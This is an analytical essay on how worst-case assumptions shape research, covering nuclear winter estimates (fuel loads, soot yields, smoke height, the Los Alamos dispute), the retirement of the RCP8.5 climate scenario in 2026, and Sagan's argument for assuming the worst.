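Nuclear winter researchers have often estimated fuel from population. Toon and colleagues assumed 11 tonnes of combustible material per person in rich countries and half as much elsewhere. A later study of Washington, D.C., found between 3 and 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use. An older survey of American cities put the average fuel load at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre of ground, well below the supposed firestorm threshold. Industrial districts exceeded it, at 44 kilograms, but residential ones had only 13.

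Even Hamburg's fuel load is uncertain. A German fire chief reported 156 kilograms per square metre, while a 1986 simulation of the same firestorm used about 26.

For South Asia, surveyors measured an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor in homes in the Indian city of Kanpur. If four-storey buildings with that load covered a third of the ground, a district would hold

30 × 4 × 1/3 = 40 kg/m²,

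almost exactly the threshold. Two-storey buildings would give half as much. The answer therefore depends on how tall and how tightly packed the buildings are, and a national average per person doesn't show that.

In *COMBUST*, Uhl, Cook and colleagues (2025) provide better data for the contiguous United States. They divided it into squares 250 metres across and estimated the combustible mass of the buildings, their contents and the cars in each. They also located petrol stations and refineries. They give low, average and high estimates for building materials, so a modeller can see how much the choice affects the result. Robock and Toon, two leading proponents of the nuclear winter hypothesis, are co-authors, and the data could replace their old assumption of 11 tonnes per person. But the data don't cover India or Pakistan.

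Fuel also has to catch fire and keep burning. A nuclear explosion flattens buildings near its centre, and concrete rubble can bury wood and furniture. The National Academies committee cites an estimate that rubble may reduce the initial fires by up to 30–40% in some cases. But broken gas pipes and overturned stoves can start new fires, and such secondary fires reportedly played a large part at Hiroshima. The committee judged it unlikely that every detonation would start a mass fire. It also knew of no climate study that had checked whether its cities met the four firestorm conditions.

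### How much soot a fire makes

Toon and colleagues assumed in 2019 that each kilogram of burned fuel gives off 20 grams of black carbon. That is 2.6 times the average of 7.68 grams for burning buildings in a recent compilation of measurements, and about 40 times the figure for forest fires. Using the building figure would cut an estimate of 5 Tg of black carbon to about 1.9 Tg. But researchers who sampled smoke from oil burning on the sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill found 39 to 53 grams per kilogram, so a city with fuel depots and a lot of plastic could exceed the average for buildings. Twenty grams is high, but better measurements might justify it for some targets.

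The smoke's composition also affects how fast it rises and how long it lasts. Black carbon heats up in sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the smoke with it. Some recent simulations treat the smoke as pure black carbon, so the simulated smoke rises fast and lasts a long time. Researchers reproduced the rise of smoke from the 2019–20 Australian wildfires by assuming it was only 2.5% black carbon, with organic compounds making up the rest. City smoke probably contains a larger share of black carbon than forest smoke, but nobody has shown that it would be pure black carbon.

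### How high the smoke rises

Rain usually washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within about a week, but smoke in the stratosphere can last for years. The world's wildfires release roughly 2 to 4 Tg of black carbon every year, not far below the 5 Tg scenario, but they don't cause a nuclear winter because most of it stays in the lower atmosphere.

In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) placed 5 Tg of soot in a climate model, between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres above India and Pakistan, without simulating the fires. Hess explains that they chose this height to match a simulation of the Hamburg firestorm and a Canadian forest fire. Observers estimated the height of Hamburg's plume at 9 to 12 kilometres. The stratosphere begins at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg but at 16 to 19 over South Asia,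 so the same plume would have to rise further to reach it there.

In the model, sunlight lifted 60–70% of the soot into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. This kind of lifting does happen, and Khaykin and colleagues (2020), in *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex*, tracked one mass of smoke up to 35 kilometres. For the Australian fires as a whole, the National Academies committee roughly estimated that 28% of the smoke particles reached the stratosphere, plus or minus 27 percentage points. That figure can't confirm or refute an assumption about burning cities, because it covers many fires, including weak ones that never produced a tall storm cloud.

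### The Los Alamos study and its critics

The main challenge came from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) studied the same war between India and Pakistan, but simulated a fire to see where its soot would go, and found no nuclear winter.

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
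|---|---|---|
| What burns | Dense districts in India and Pakistan | A suburb of Atlanta, Georgia |
| Black carbon | 5 Tg | 3.7 Tg |
| Starting height | 9–13.5 km, set in advance | Mostly below 12 km, from the fire simulation |
| Air around the fire | Not simulated | Dry and stable |
| Time for the soot to fall to 37% of its initial mass | 8.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Effect on climate | Coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years | Much smaller, with detectable cooling limited to five years |

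The teams disagreed about the fire but agreed about most of the climate science. They used versions of the same climate model, and when Reisner's team started theirs with 5 Tg of soot at the height Mills's team had chosen, it produced similar cooling.

Robock and two colleagues replied in 2019 that the Atlanta suburb held far too little fuel for a firestorm. They calculated that it had 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre in the area of the attack and 9.1 across the whole simulated area. An average temperate forest has 11.5. They also criticised the dry air, the wind speed and the length of the simulation, which covered only 40 minutes, while the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

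In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) defended the short simulation by arguing that the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises early. They put the surface wind at 2.4 metres per second, which is below the firestorm limit. They also ran new simulations with more fuel, up to 720 kilograms per square metre, and argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because concrete buildings dominate there. But they agreed that the fire in their original simulation had not been a firestorm, although the summary of the 2018 paper had called it one.

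Both sides said they were modelling the worst case. Mills's team meant a firestorm in every city, while Reisner's team meant a simulation in which no buildings collapsed into rubble, which made the fire burn more fiercely. Reisner's team also assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which they later called an upper bound. This is equivalent to 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, 50 times the value Toon's group used. With measured values, the same fire would have had a negligible effect on the global climate, according to the National Academies committee.

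The Los Alamos calculation combined an impossibly high soot yield with a low fuel load. The first error does not offset the second, because fuel also supplies the heat that lifts the smoke, and extra soot makes little difference if rain soon removes most of it. The result is a worst case for the suburb it modelled, but it is much less informative about the centre of Karachi or Mumbai.

Later work supports Robock's objection about dry air. When water vapour in a rising plume condenses, it releases heat, which lifts the smoke higher. Redfern and colleagues simulated fires of two sizes in different weather and found that humidity affected smoke height more than wind or air stability did. According to the National Academies committee, condensation can raise a plume by several kilometres. But Redfern's team, which included Toon, modelled the lift from moisture without modelling how rain washes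 smoke out of the air. Reisner's team agreed that the question needed more research.

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues simulated plumes in moist air and varied the amount of fuel. Fires that lifted smoke only 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on climate, while more intense fires had a serious one. ZME Science reports cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if dense city districts burn and little or none if only suburbs do. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. On these results, each camp could be roughly right about the kind of area it modelled, although the cooling from dense cities would end sooner than Mills's team calculated.

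### Cooling and famine

The National Academies committee considers the climate's response much better understood than the fires that precede it or the social effects that follow. Mills's team found that frosts would shorten growing seasons by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years after the war. Some historical evidence links sudden cooling to hunger. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) compares the forecast with the famines after the 1815 eruption of Tambora. But the number of deaths would also depend on food stocks, trade and how governments behaved, and few researchers have modelled how crops respond to abrupt cooling.

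A larger amount of soot isn't worse in every respect. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimated skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Soot blocks ultraviolet light, but it also damages the ozone layer, which lets more of that light through. The scenario with 5 Tg of soot caused up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century, while the 150 Tg scenario prevented about 17,000. An analyst who picked the larger amount to be cautious would have missed the possible increase in skin cancer deaths.

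Xu's team took both amounts of soot from earlier simulations, so their results depend on all of those simulations' assumptions about targets and fires. But the paper's summary for general readers leaves out these assumptions and begins by stating that a nuclear war "would inject massive amounts of soot into the upper atmosphere".

### Single scenarios and probabilities

According to the National Academies committee, uncertainty grows at every step from the first warhead to the last social effect. The committee did no modelling of its own, so it could not replace 5 Tg with a better figure. But a short calculation shows how much two of its criticisms matter together. With 20 city targets instead of 100, and 7.68 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel instead of 20, the 5 Tg becomes

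5 × 0.2 × 0.384 ≈ 0.4 Tg.

This is only one possible combination, and other choices would raise the total. In their 2019 study, which included larger bombs, the lowest amount Toon and colleagues considered was 5 Tg.

*A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the soot from each detonation as a probability distribution. Its author thinks the main question is whether modern cities would have firestorms at all, but could not find a fair way to weight the two possibilities and calls the resulting distribution "highly subjective".

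The chance of the 5 Tg scenario depends partly on how correlated firestorms are between cities. Suppose that each of 100 bombed cities has a 50% chance of a firestorm, that a firestorm sends up 0.05 Tg of soot, and that other fires send up none. The average is then 2.5 Tg, and reaching 5 Tg requires a firestorm in every city. If the cities are independent, between 40 and 60 will almost always have firestorms, and the chance that all 100 will is about 1 in 10³⁰. But the 50% may instead express ignorance about whether concrete cities can sustain firestorms. In that case, all of them might have firestorms or none might, and the 5 Tg scenario has a 50% chance. The real correlation is probably between these extremes, since cities in one region share building methods but differ in weather and layout. So a critic can't dismiss the scenario just by multiplying a hundred probabilities.

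A single mild simulation can't establish a probability either. Reisner and colleagues concluded in 2018 that significant global cooling was "highly unlikely". A year later, they wrote in their reply to Robock that researchers had to fill critical gaps before they could meaningfully assess the probability of nuclear winter. The second statement fits the evidence better. Salem (2025) reports in *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* that speakers at the launch of the 2025 review recommended studying the "realm of possible outcomes" more and extreme cases less.

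### Accusations of bias

Both camps have faced suspicion about their motives. Mother Jones pointed out that Los Alamos makes nuclear weapons, and the US agency responsible for those weapons helped pay for the 2018 study and funded the National Academies' review. On the other side, Sagan's campaigning gave critics reason to see nuclear winter as an argument for disarmament. According to the forum post, modelling teams in general "may have political agendas".

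Reisner's team worked at a weapons laboratory, and this affected their inputs. Hess reports that it made them reluctant to model an attack on a foreign city, which helps to explain why their study of a war in South Asia modelled a fire in a suburb in Georgia. A different weakness of the case for nuclear winter is that it depends heavily on a small group of researchers. Toon was an author of both TTAPS and the 2014 study, as well as Redfern's simulations and the COMBUST data, and Robock worked on several of the same projects, so their studies are less independent of one another than their number suggests.

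However, where researchers work doesn't reliably predict what they find. Wagman's team worked mainly at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, and still found that fires in dense cities could cool the global climate.

### Extreme assumptions and uncertain ones

The assumption that every bomb starts a firestorm is the clearest exaggeration, because the Nagasaki bomb did not start one. Assuming that the smoke is pure black carbon is also extreme, since measured smoke contains organic compounds. Assuming that a whole arsenal is used is extreme too, but fewer studies did so than critics imply. Some of the Los Alamos assumptions were just as extreme. One was that a fire turns all its carbon into soot, which no ordinary fire does. Others were completely dry air and a suburb's fuel load, which are unrealistically mild for an attack on the largest cities of South Asia.

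Other assumptions are questionable but not demonstrably wrong. Twenty grams of soot per kilogram of fuel is high for buildings but low for oil. Nobody has measured how a concrete city burns after a nuclear explosion, or how much of its soot rain would remove. The soot's starting height of 9 to 13.5 kilometres is reasonable for a fire like Hamburg's but probably too high for a fire in a suburb.

Replacing the extreme values with typical ones would probably lower the estimates of cooling, but a war that burned many dense city centres in humid weather could still cause a nuclear winter. The evidence doesn't yet show how likely that is.

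## The highest emissions scenario in climate research

Climate scientists have argued for years about RCP8.5, a worst-case scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions. Its creators chose it to represent the upper end of a range, but many authors later presented it as the expected future. In 2026, the researchers who design such scenarios declared its emissions implausible. Lower emissions could still lead to the temperatures projected under RCP8.5 if the climate responds more strongly than scientists expect.

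### Coal, population and policy

Nobody can predict how much coal, oil and gas people will burn this century, so climate modellers use a few standard scenarios. In 2011 researchers published a set of four, the representative concentration pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing measures how far greenhouse gases and other human influences have shifted the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off.

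In RCP8.5, governments adopt no climate policies and the population grows to about 12 billion by 2100. Coal use rises fivefold and annual carbon dioxide emissions triple. When oil runs short, people turn coal into fuel for their vehicles. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that continued growth in coal seemed realistic when the scenario was developed. Global emissions had risen by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries.

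A successor, SSP5-8.5, followed in 2017. It assumes a different future, in which little more than 7 billion people live in 2100 but are much richer and still depend on fossil fuels. Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, says that the designers of SSP5-8.5 kept the forcing of 8.5 for continuity with the older scenario. The population in 2100 is more than a third lower in the new scenario than in the old one, so the forcing clearly didn't come from a fresh estimate of where the world was heading.

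The scenario's assumed return to coal drew the most criticism. In 2017 the energy researchers Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this, and called such a return "exceptionally unlikely".

### Why modellers want a high scenario

To study how rainfall would change in a world 4°C warmer, a scientist needs simulations that get that hot. Few models reach 4°C by 2100 under moderate emissions, but many do under RCP8.5. The scientist can take the years in which each model passes 4°C and describe what those years have in common, without claiming that the world will ever get that warm. Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, notes that the US National Climate Assessment relies heavily on this method. Economists also need results from very warm worlds to estimate how damage grows with temperature. Like the dam's engineers, these researchers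 don't need to know how likely the extreme case is.

Climate models also take a lot of computing power to run, so researchers have to choose scenarios that are far apart. RealClimate (2026), a website run by climate scientists, gives the example of ice sheets, which the standard climate models don't yet fully include. Separate teams ran ice-sheet models using climate results from just two scenarios, RCP8.5 and the lowest one, RCP2.6, to bracket the possibilities.

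### How it became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios in the scientific literature of the time. This doesn't mean there was a 10% chance of emissions that high, because modelling teams publish scenarios for many reasons and a collection of them isn't a random sample of futures. The ranking also compares RCP8.5 only with other scenarios that assume no climate policy, some of which had emissions as low as those of the much milder RCP4.5.

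However, RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs that assumed no climate policy, so it was an obvious choice for researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) partly blame this use on poor communication between the energy modellers who write the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

The phrase "business as usual" made the mistake easier, because it can mean either a world without climate policy or the world we should expect if nothing changes. In 2021 Chris Field, a former co-chair of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that describing RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies "remains 100% accurate". Pielke (2026) quotes this passage against them in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*.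 They were right if the phrase means only that governments have no climate policy. But RCP8.5 had higher emissions than most pathways without climate policy, which a reader would not guess from the label.

The evidence on how often RCP8.5 was labelled "business-as-usual" is mostly testimony. Scientific American reported in 2020 that climate studies often used the label, and Hausfather and colleagues say that many people portrayed the scenario as the most likely outcome. *RIP8.5*, an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, reports a count of more than 30,000 papers on Google Scholar since 2018. That count shows how widely researchers used RCP8.5, but many of those papers may have described it correctly. The label was common enough for two very senior scientists to defend it in public, but none of this evidence shows what share of papers used it.

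Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then grew more slowly, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5. This made it harder to defend calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". In 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues in *Nature* to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome.

### The new scenarios of April 2026

The scenarios for the next IPCC report come from a committee of climate and energy modellers. The IPCC doesn't run that committee, although President Trump said in May 2026 that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, all meant to be plausible, meaning that they have a non-negligible likelihood. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and give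 no probabilities, because estimating them would take assumptions that researchers in the field don't share.

Van Vuuren's team judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have grown too slowly. Pielke, a political scientist and longstanding critic of the scenario, agrees that it is implausible but disputes that cheap renewables or climate policy made it so. He also says that the old scenarios "describe impossible futures", which goes further than the paper, since a negligible likelihood isn't zero. Van Vuuren's team warn that the real future could fall outside the range of their scenarios.

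Researchers who welcome the change disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Chris Smith, a co-author of the new paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was still a plausible future in 2010 and that progress on emissions has since ruled it out. Hausfather and colleagues doubt that a tripling of emissions was ever very plausible. They estimate that the no-policy scenarios in the literature averaged about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under current policies. On that estimate, policy and technology account for only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and current policies, and most of the gap comes from starting with a scenario that was too high. They admit that nobody can know what would have happened without any climate policy.

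The highest new scenario is called High, and its emissions are meant to be "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon their climate policies, countries stop cooperating, and clean technology stops getting cheaper. Van Vuuren's team say that it isn't business as usual. Part of it is already happening in the United States, which has left the Paris climate agreement and whose emissions rose in 2025.

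High still makes some odd assumptions. In it, people burn considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves worth extracting today, though less than the estimated total in the ground. Climate change also does no damage to the economy, however hot it gets. The designers left damage out because other researchers will use the scenario to calculate it and would otherwise count it twice. But a world that warms by more than 3°C might burn less fuel because it was poorer or because frightened voters demanded it. Van Vuuren's team therefore say the scenario is plausible only if climate change has no such effects.

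*The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) compares the April placeholder figures for High, the highest emissions scenario, with the final ones from July. Total fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell by about a fifth, from 4,349 billion tonnes to 3,438 billion, when results from a full energy model replaced the placeholders.

In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through FaIR, a simple climate model quick enough to run hundreds of times with different settings. His totals differ from Pielke's because they include land use and begin in 2024.

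| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100, with 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 126 | about 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High (new) | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium (new, current policies) | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Very Low (new) | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The climate scientist Johan Rockström says in the Los Angeles Times' *The worst climate future is less likely* (2026) that the future can't be as bad as scientists thought or as good as they hoped. The highest scenarios behind the previous three rounds of models all reached between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming, and the new set is the first in which that maximum has fallen. The minimum has risen, and every new scenario now passes 1.5°C, the more ambitious goal of the Paris Agreement, at least for some decades.

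According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), a United Nations report from October 2026 projects 5°F (about 2.8°C) of warming by 2100 on the world's current path. This supports the figures in the middle of the table.

Ending the table at 2100 understates the warming in the higher scenarios, because the planet keeps warming for as long as people emit carbon dioxide. In Hausfather's runs, the High scenario has about a 60% chance of passing 4°C by 2150 and about a 20% chance of passing 5°C.

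### Implausible emissions and plausible temperatures

Rockström's "can't be as bad" is too strong. To get from emissions to temperature, a modeller has to estimate how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air and how strongly the climate responds to it, and both are uncertain. Thawing permafrost or dying forests could release more carbon, and the planet could be more sensitive than it is in the average model. A middling emissions scenario could then produce the temperatures people associate with RCP8.5.

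In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (2026), Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, estimated the chance of this. He too used FaIR, with 841 settings for properties such as the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and how fast the ocean takes up heat. All 841 are consistent with the warming observed so far. He ran them with the emissions of SSP5-8.5 and then with those of SSP2-4.5, an older middle scenario roughly comparable with the new Medium. In 0.5% of the SSP2-4.5 runs, warming exceeded the median for SSP5-8.5.

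The result rests on about four runs, which is 0.5% of 841. If the runs are independent draws from what scientists believe about the climate, four out of 841 is compatible with a true share from about 1 in 770 to 1 in 80. The result also depends on the threshold. Hausfather asked how often the new Medium scenario passes 4°C, a threshold below his median for SSP5-8.5, and found a chance of about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150.

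*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, by Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, accounts for uncertainty in both emissions and the climate. It finds a median radiative forcing of 5.1 watts per square metre in 2100, and about a 0.5% chance that forcing will exceed 8.5, the level in RCP8.5. This differs from Dessler's 0.5%, which is the chance of reaching RCP8.5's typical temperature if people emit a middling amount.

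Dessler's calculation supports using the median of SSP5-8.5 as a severe but possible temperature. It doesn't support using the hotter half of that scenario's range, which reaches 6.2°C at the 95th percentile, so it doesn't justify taking the hottest model under SSP5-8.5 as a worst case. Projections that high combine implausible emissions with an unusually sensitive climate, which is another case of compounding conservatism.

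With SSP5-8.5 emissions, the air in 2100 holds nearly twice as much carbon dioxide as with SSP2-4.5. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic and affects how plants grow, whatever the temperature. A simulation driven by SSP5-8.5 can therefore stand in for a middle-emissions scenario with high warming in a study of heatwaves, but not in a study of coral or wheat.

### Whether a 1-in-200 result belongs in an assessment

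European insurers have to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that they would expect it only once in 200. A chance of that size is not too small to plan for. Whether it matters much depends on how much worse the outcome would be. Suppose that the expected amount of warming does one unit of harm and the 1-in-200 outcome does 50. The expected harm is then

0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 50 = 1.245,

so the extreme case adds about a quarter to the total. If it does only three units of harm, it adds 1%, and a busy official could reasonably skip it. Nobody can tell which of these is closer without studying the extreme case, and that is a good reason to include it in an assessment.

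The label should give the probability and the condition it depends on, for example "warming with about a 1-in-200 chance if emissions follow a middle path". "High-emissions future" would be wrong, because Dessler's calculation combines ordinary emissions with an extreme climate response. An official who read that label might conclude that cutting coal use had removed the danger.

Dessler calls removing the old scenarios a "cardinal sin" of risk assessment because, he argues, it assumes the worst case will not happen. But removing them would assume this only if nothing replaced them. As he acknowledges, researchers could study the most sensitive models under middle emissions directly, but few have done so, and an assessment has to use the studies that exist. The shortage of such studies is a good reason to leave an old report alone, but a weaker reason to base new research on SSP5-8.5.

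Some researchers have started to look for worst cases in the disagreement between climate models instead of assuming extreme emissions. Tandon (2026), in *Limiting global warming to 2C would not ‘rule out’ extreme impacts*, describes a study of droughts in farming regions and floods in populated areas. The worst model results at 2°C of warming were often more severe than the average results at 3 or 4°C.

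### The "Climate Endgame" debate

The same distinction between emissions and temperatures matters in the debate over whether scientists study extreme climate change too little or too much. In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called the possibility of worldwide societal collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". They proposed research on mass extinctions and on how warming could kill very large numbers of people or set off wars, political breakdown or financial crises. They wanted researchers to combine the results in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". Their evidence included a count of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports, in which warming of 3°C or more came up less often than its likelihood would justify.

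Matthew Burgess wrote a reply with Pielke and Ritchie, two of the best-known critics of RCP8.5. They agreed that catastrophic risks deserve study but denied that researchers neglect them, since RCP8.5 and similar scenarios were among the most used in the field. They also worried that exaggerating risks makes people anxious. Kemp's team answered that catastrophic risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

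The two sides were counting different things. Burgess and his co-authors counted emissions scenarios, and the very heavy use of RCP8.5 supports them. But a paper that runs a crop model under RCP8.5 usually covers only the harvest, not whether governments would ban food exports or hungry neighbours would fight. There can be thousands of such papers even if almost nobody studies the wider consequences that Kemp's team wanted studied.

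Their case doesn't depend on RCP8.5 either, since lower emissions could still cause severe warming if the climate is sensitive enough. Under the 2026 revision, the hottest outcomes this century are less likely, but the gap in research on social collapse remains. Burgess's side is more convincing on emissions scenarios and Kemp's side on the consequences for society, but neither established how likely a collapse is.

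### Action by the US government

In May 2025 the White House issued an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It cited RCP8.5 as an example of the previous government's misleading use of science, and fairly described it as a worst case with highly unlikely assumptions about coal. But the order criticised agencies for using RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, and the scientists' warnings it cited in support were against presenting RCP8.5 as likely, not against using it to study high warming.

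The main target was the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a 2023 report that federal agencies use to plan for floods, fires and rising seas. The Climate Working Group's *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, a draft proposal, claims that the assessment violates the order and that the government must replace it.

The administration chose a smaller step on 25 August 2026, when it proposed adding caveats that call the assessment's worst-case projections implausible (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, 2026). *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin, 2026) quotes an instruction telling agencies not to treat those scenarios as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant". The proposal also says that authoritative federal work should not use them at all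 (Los Angeles Times, *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment*, 2026).

Most of that instruction is correct but unnecessary, because the assessment already labeled the scenario correctly, whatever research papers did. Dessler checked all 113 mentions of RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 in the assessment, which fall in 98 passages. The assessment calls the scenario "very high" in 84 of them and "high" in six, gives no description in the other eight, and never calls it business as usual. The National Academies' *Review of the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023) had approved of terms such as "very high" because they better reflected the scenarios' likelihood.

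Only the last term, "policy-relevant", would change what agencies do, and it doesn't follow from the others. Kopp accepts that the scenarios are not central, but notes that flood defences, emergency plans and financial stress tests routinely deal with events that nobody expects. He adds that the assessment's lowest scenario is even less likely than its highest.

The public had 15 days to comment. Carlos Martinez of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the government had not consulted the report's authors. A coalition of state attorneys general opposed the change, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026). The administration had already dismissed the more than 400 experts who were starting work on the sixth assessment, where scientists would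 normally have reconsidered the scenarios. Some of those experts contributed to *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States* (2026), a list of topics for whoever writes the next assessment. News reports up to early December 2026 did not mention a final decision on the amendment.

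## The argument that it is prudent to assume the worst

In nuclear winter and climate research, scientists can describe terrible outcomes without knowing how likely they are. Some people conclude that governments should assume the worst, because underestimating the danger could be an irreparable mistake. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who co-wrote TTAPS, made a similar argument about nuclear winter, although he had earlier said that apocalyptic predictions need unusually good evidence.

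### Sagan's revolver

In the mid-1980s, some people held that governments should leave nuclear winter out of their policies as long as its effects were uncertain. Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, cites Edward Teller, a physicist who helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, as an example. Sagan found this position curious because military planners prepared for the worst that the Soviets could do, whether or not it was likely, but assumed the best about nuclear winter until somebody could prove otherwise.

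The charge of inconsistency is fair, but planners could resolve it either by starting to assume the worst about nuclear winter or by no longer assuming it about the Soviets. They may also have a reason to treat the two differently, since an enemy, unlike smoke, can look for a country's weak points.

Sagan also used a comparison he credited to S. Schneider's testimony to Congress. A revolver has six chambers and holds an unknown number of cartridges, "probably more than zero". You spin the chambers and put the gun to your head. Would you act very differently if you knew it held one cartridge rather than five or six?

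Almost nobody would pull the trigger, but the comparison assumes much of what people dispute about nuclear winter. If the gun holds at least one cartridge, the chance of death is at least one in six. Someone who is only 90% sure that it's loaded still faces a chance of at least 15%. They can also remove the danger completely, without giving anything up, by refusing to pull the trigger. A government worried about nuclear winter has no such minimum probability. It would have to give something up to reduce the danger, and other countries would still have their weapons.

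### Evidence for apocalyptic predictions

*Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) begins by saying that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about less serious matters. The prudence argument seems to require the reverse, because it implies that governments should act on weaker evidence when more is at stake.

The two positions are compatible if one is about what to believe and the other is about what to do. A toxicologist can refuse to say that a chemical causes cancer and still want it kept out of drinking water until the tests are finished. Sagan makes a similar distinction later in the article when he says that nobody can know the worst would happen, but that it is wise to contemplate it, "especially when its probability is not extremely small".

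Prudence and accuracy conflict when a scientist builds a margin of safety into the prediction itself. Sagan reports that winds might moderate the cooling by about 30%, so that temperatures would fall by, for example, 30°C instead of 40°C. He left this correction out of the rest of his discussion to provide "a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that could have prolonged the cold, so not every part of his description was exaggerated. But readers who wanted to know what scientists expected got a figure for the cooling he had deliberately left too high.

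Sagan's treatment of the world's arsenals was better. He estimated that the threshold for a climatic catastrophe was between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and then said that prudent policy would assume a number below that range. Because he stated the estimate and the margin separately, readers could accept one without the other.

### The argument in four premises

Put generally, the argument has four premises:

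1. The worst outcome is really possible.
2. It would be far worse than the cost of guarding against it.
3. Nobody can establish its probability.
4. Waiting for proof could be fatal.

The conclusion is that governments should plan as if the worst will happen. This goes further than Sagan did, but it is a familiar way of thinking. Schneier, a computer security specialist, describes it in his 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking* as imagining the worst possible outcome and then "acting as if it were a certainty".

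### What counts as possible

The first premise has to meet Betz's test, which counts an outcome as a real possibility only if it is consistent with what scientists know. Scientists may be able to show that an outcome passes or fails this test, but often they can do neither.

For example, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group replied that no consistent physical theory allowed such black holes to be stable and to absorb matter. Betz thinks that the collider is presumably safe, but objects that there could be a theory nobody has thought of yet, so on his view the physicists hadn't strictly proved the disaster impossible. But nobody had shown that it was possible either, and the prudence argument requires more than a failure to rule something out, because otherwise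 it would count against almost everything people do.

The case for nuclear winter is much stronger. Hiroshima had a firestorm, and sunlight has lifted wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere, so serious cooling after a nuclear war is consistent with what scientists know. The evidence that such cooling would cause human extinction is weaker. The biologists whom Sagan quotes said only that they could not exclude it. A page later he describes the death of everyone on Earth as something that "now seems possible". If an advocate gives evidence for severe cooling in the first premise and counts the loss as extinction in the second, the two premises are about different outcomes.

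There is still a reason to take unproven dangers seriously. According to Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, the American government scientists responsible for understanding nuclear weapons were completely unaware of nuclear winter before TTAPS. They could not have listed it as a possible outcome. This is a good argument for research and for keeping some reserves, but it doesn't support any particular worst case, because nobody can predict the next surprise.

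### What a precaution costs

Schneier complains that worst-case thinking is "only half of the cost-benefit equation". When a volcano in Iceland filled the air with ash in 2010, letting aircraft fly risked a crash, but grounding them could also kill people because organs would not arrive in time for transplants. Anyone who considered only the crash would have thought that grounding every flight was obviously safe.

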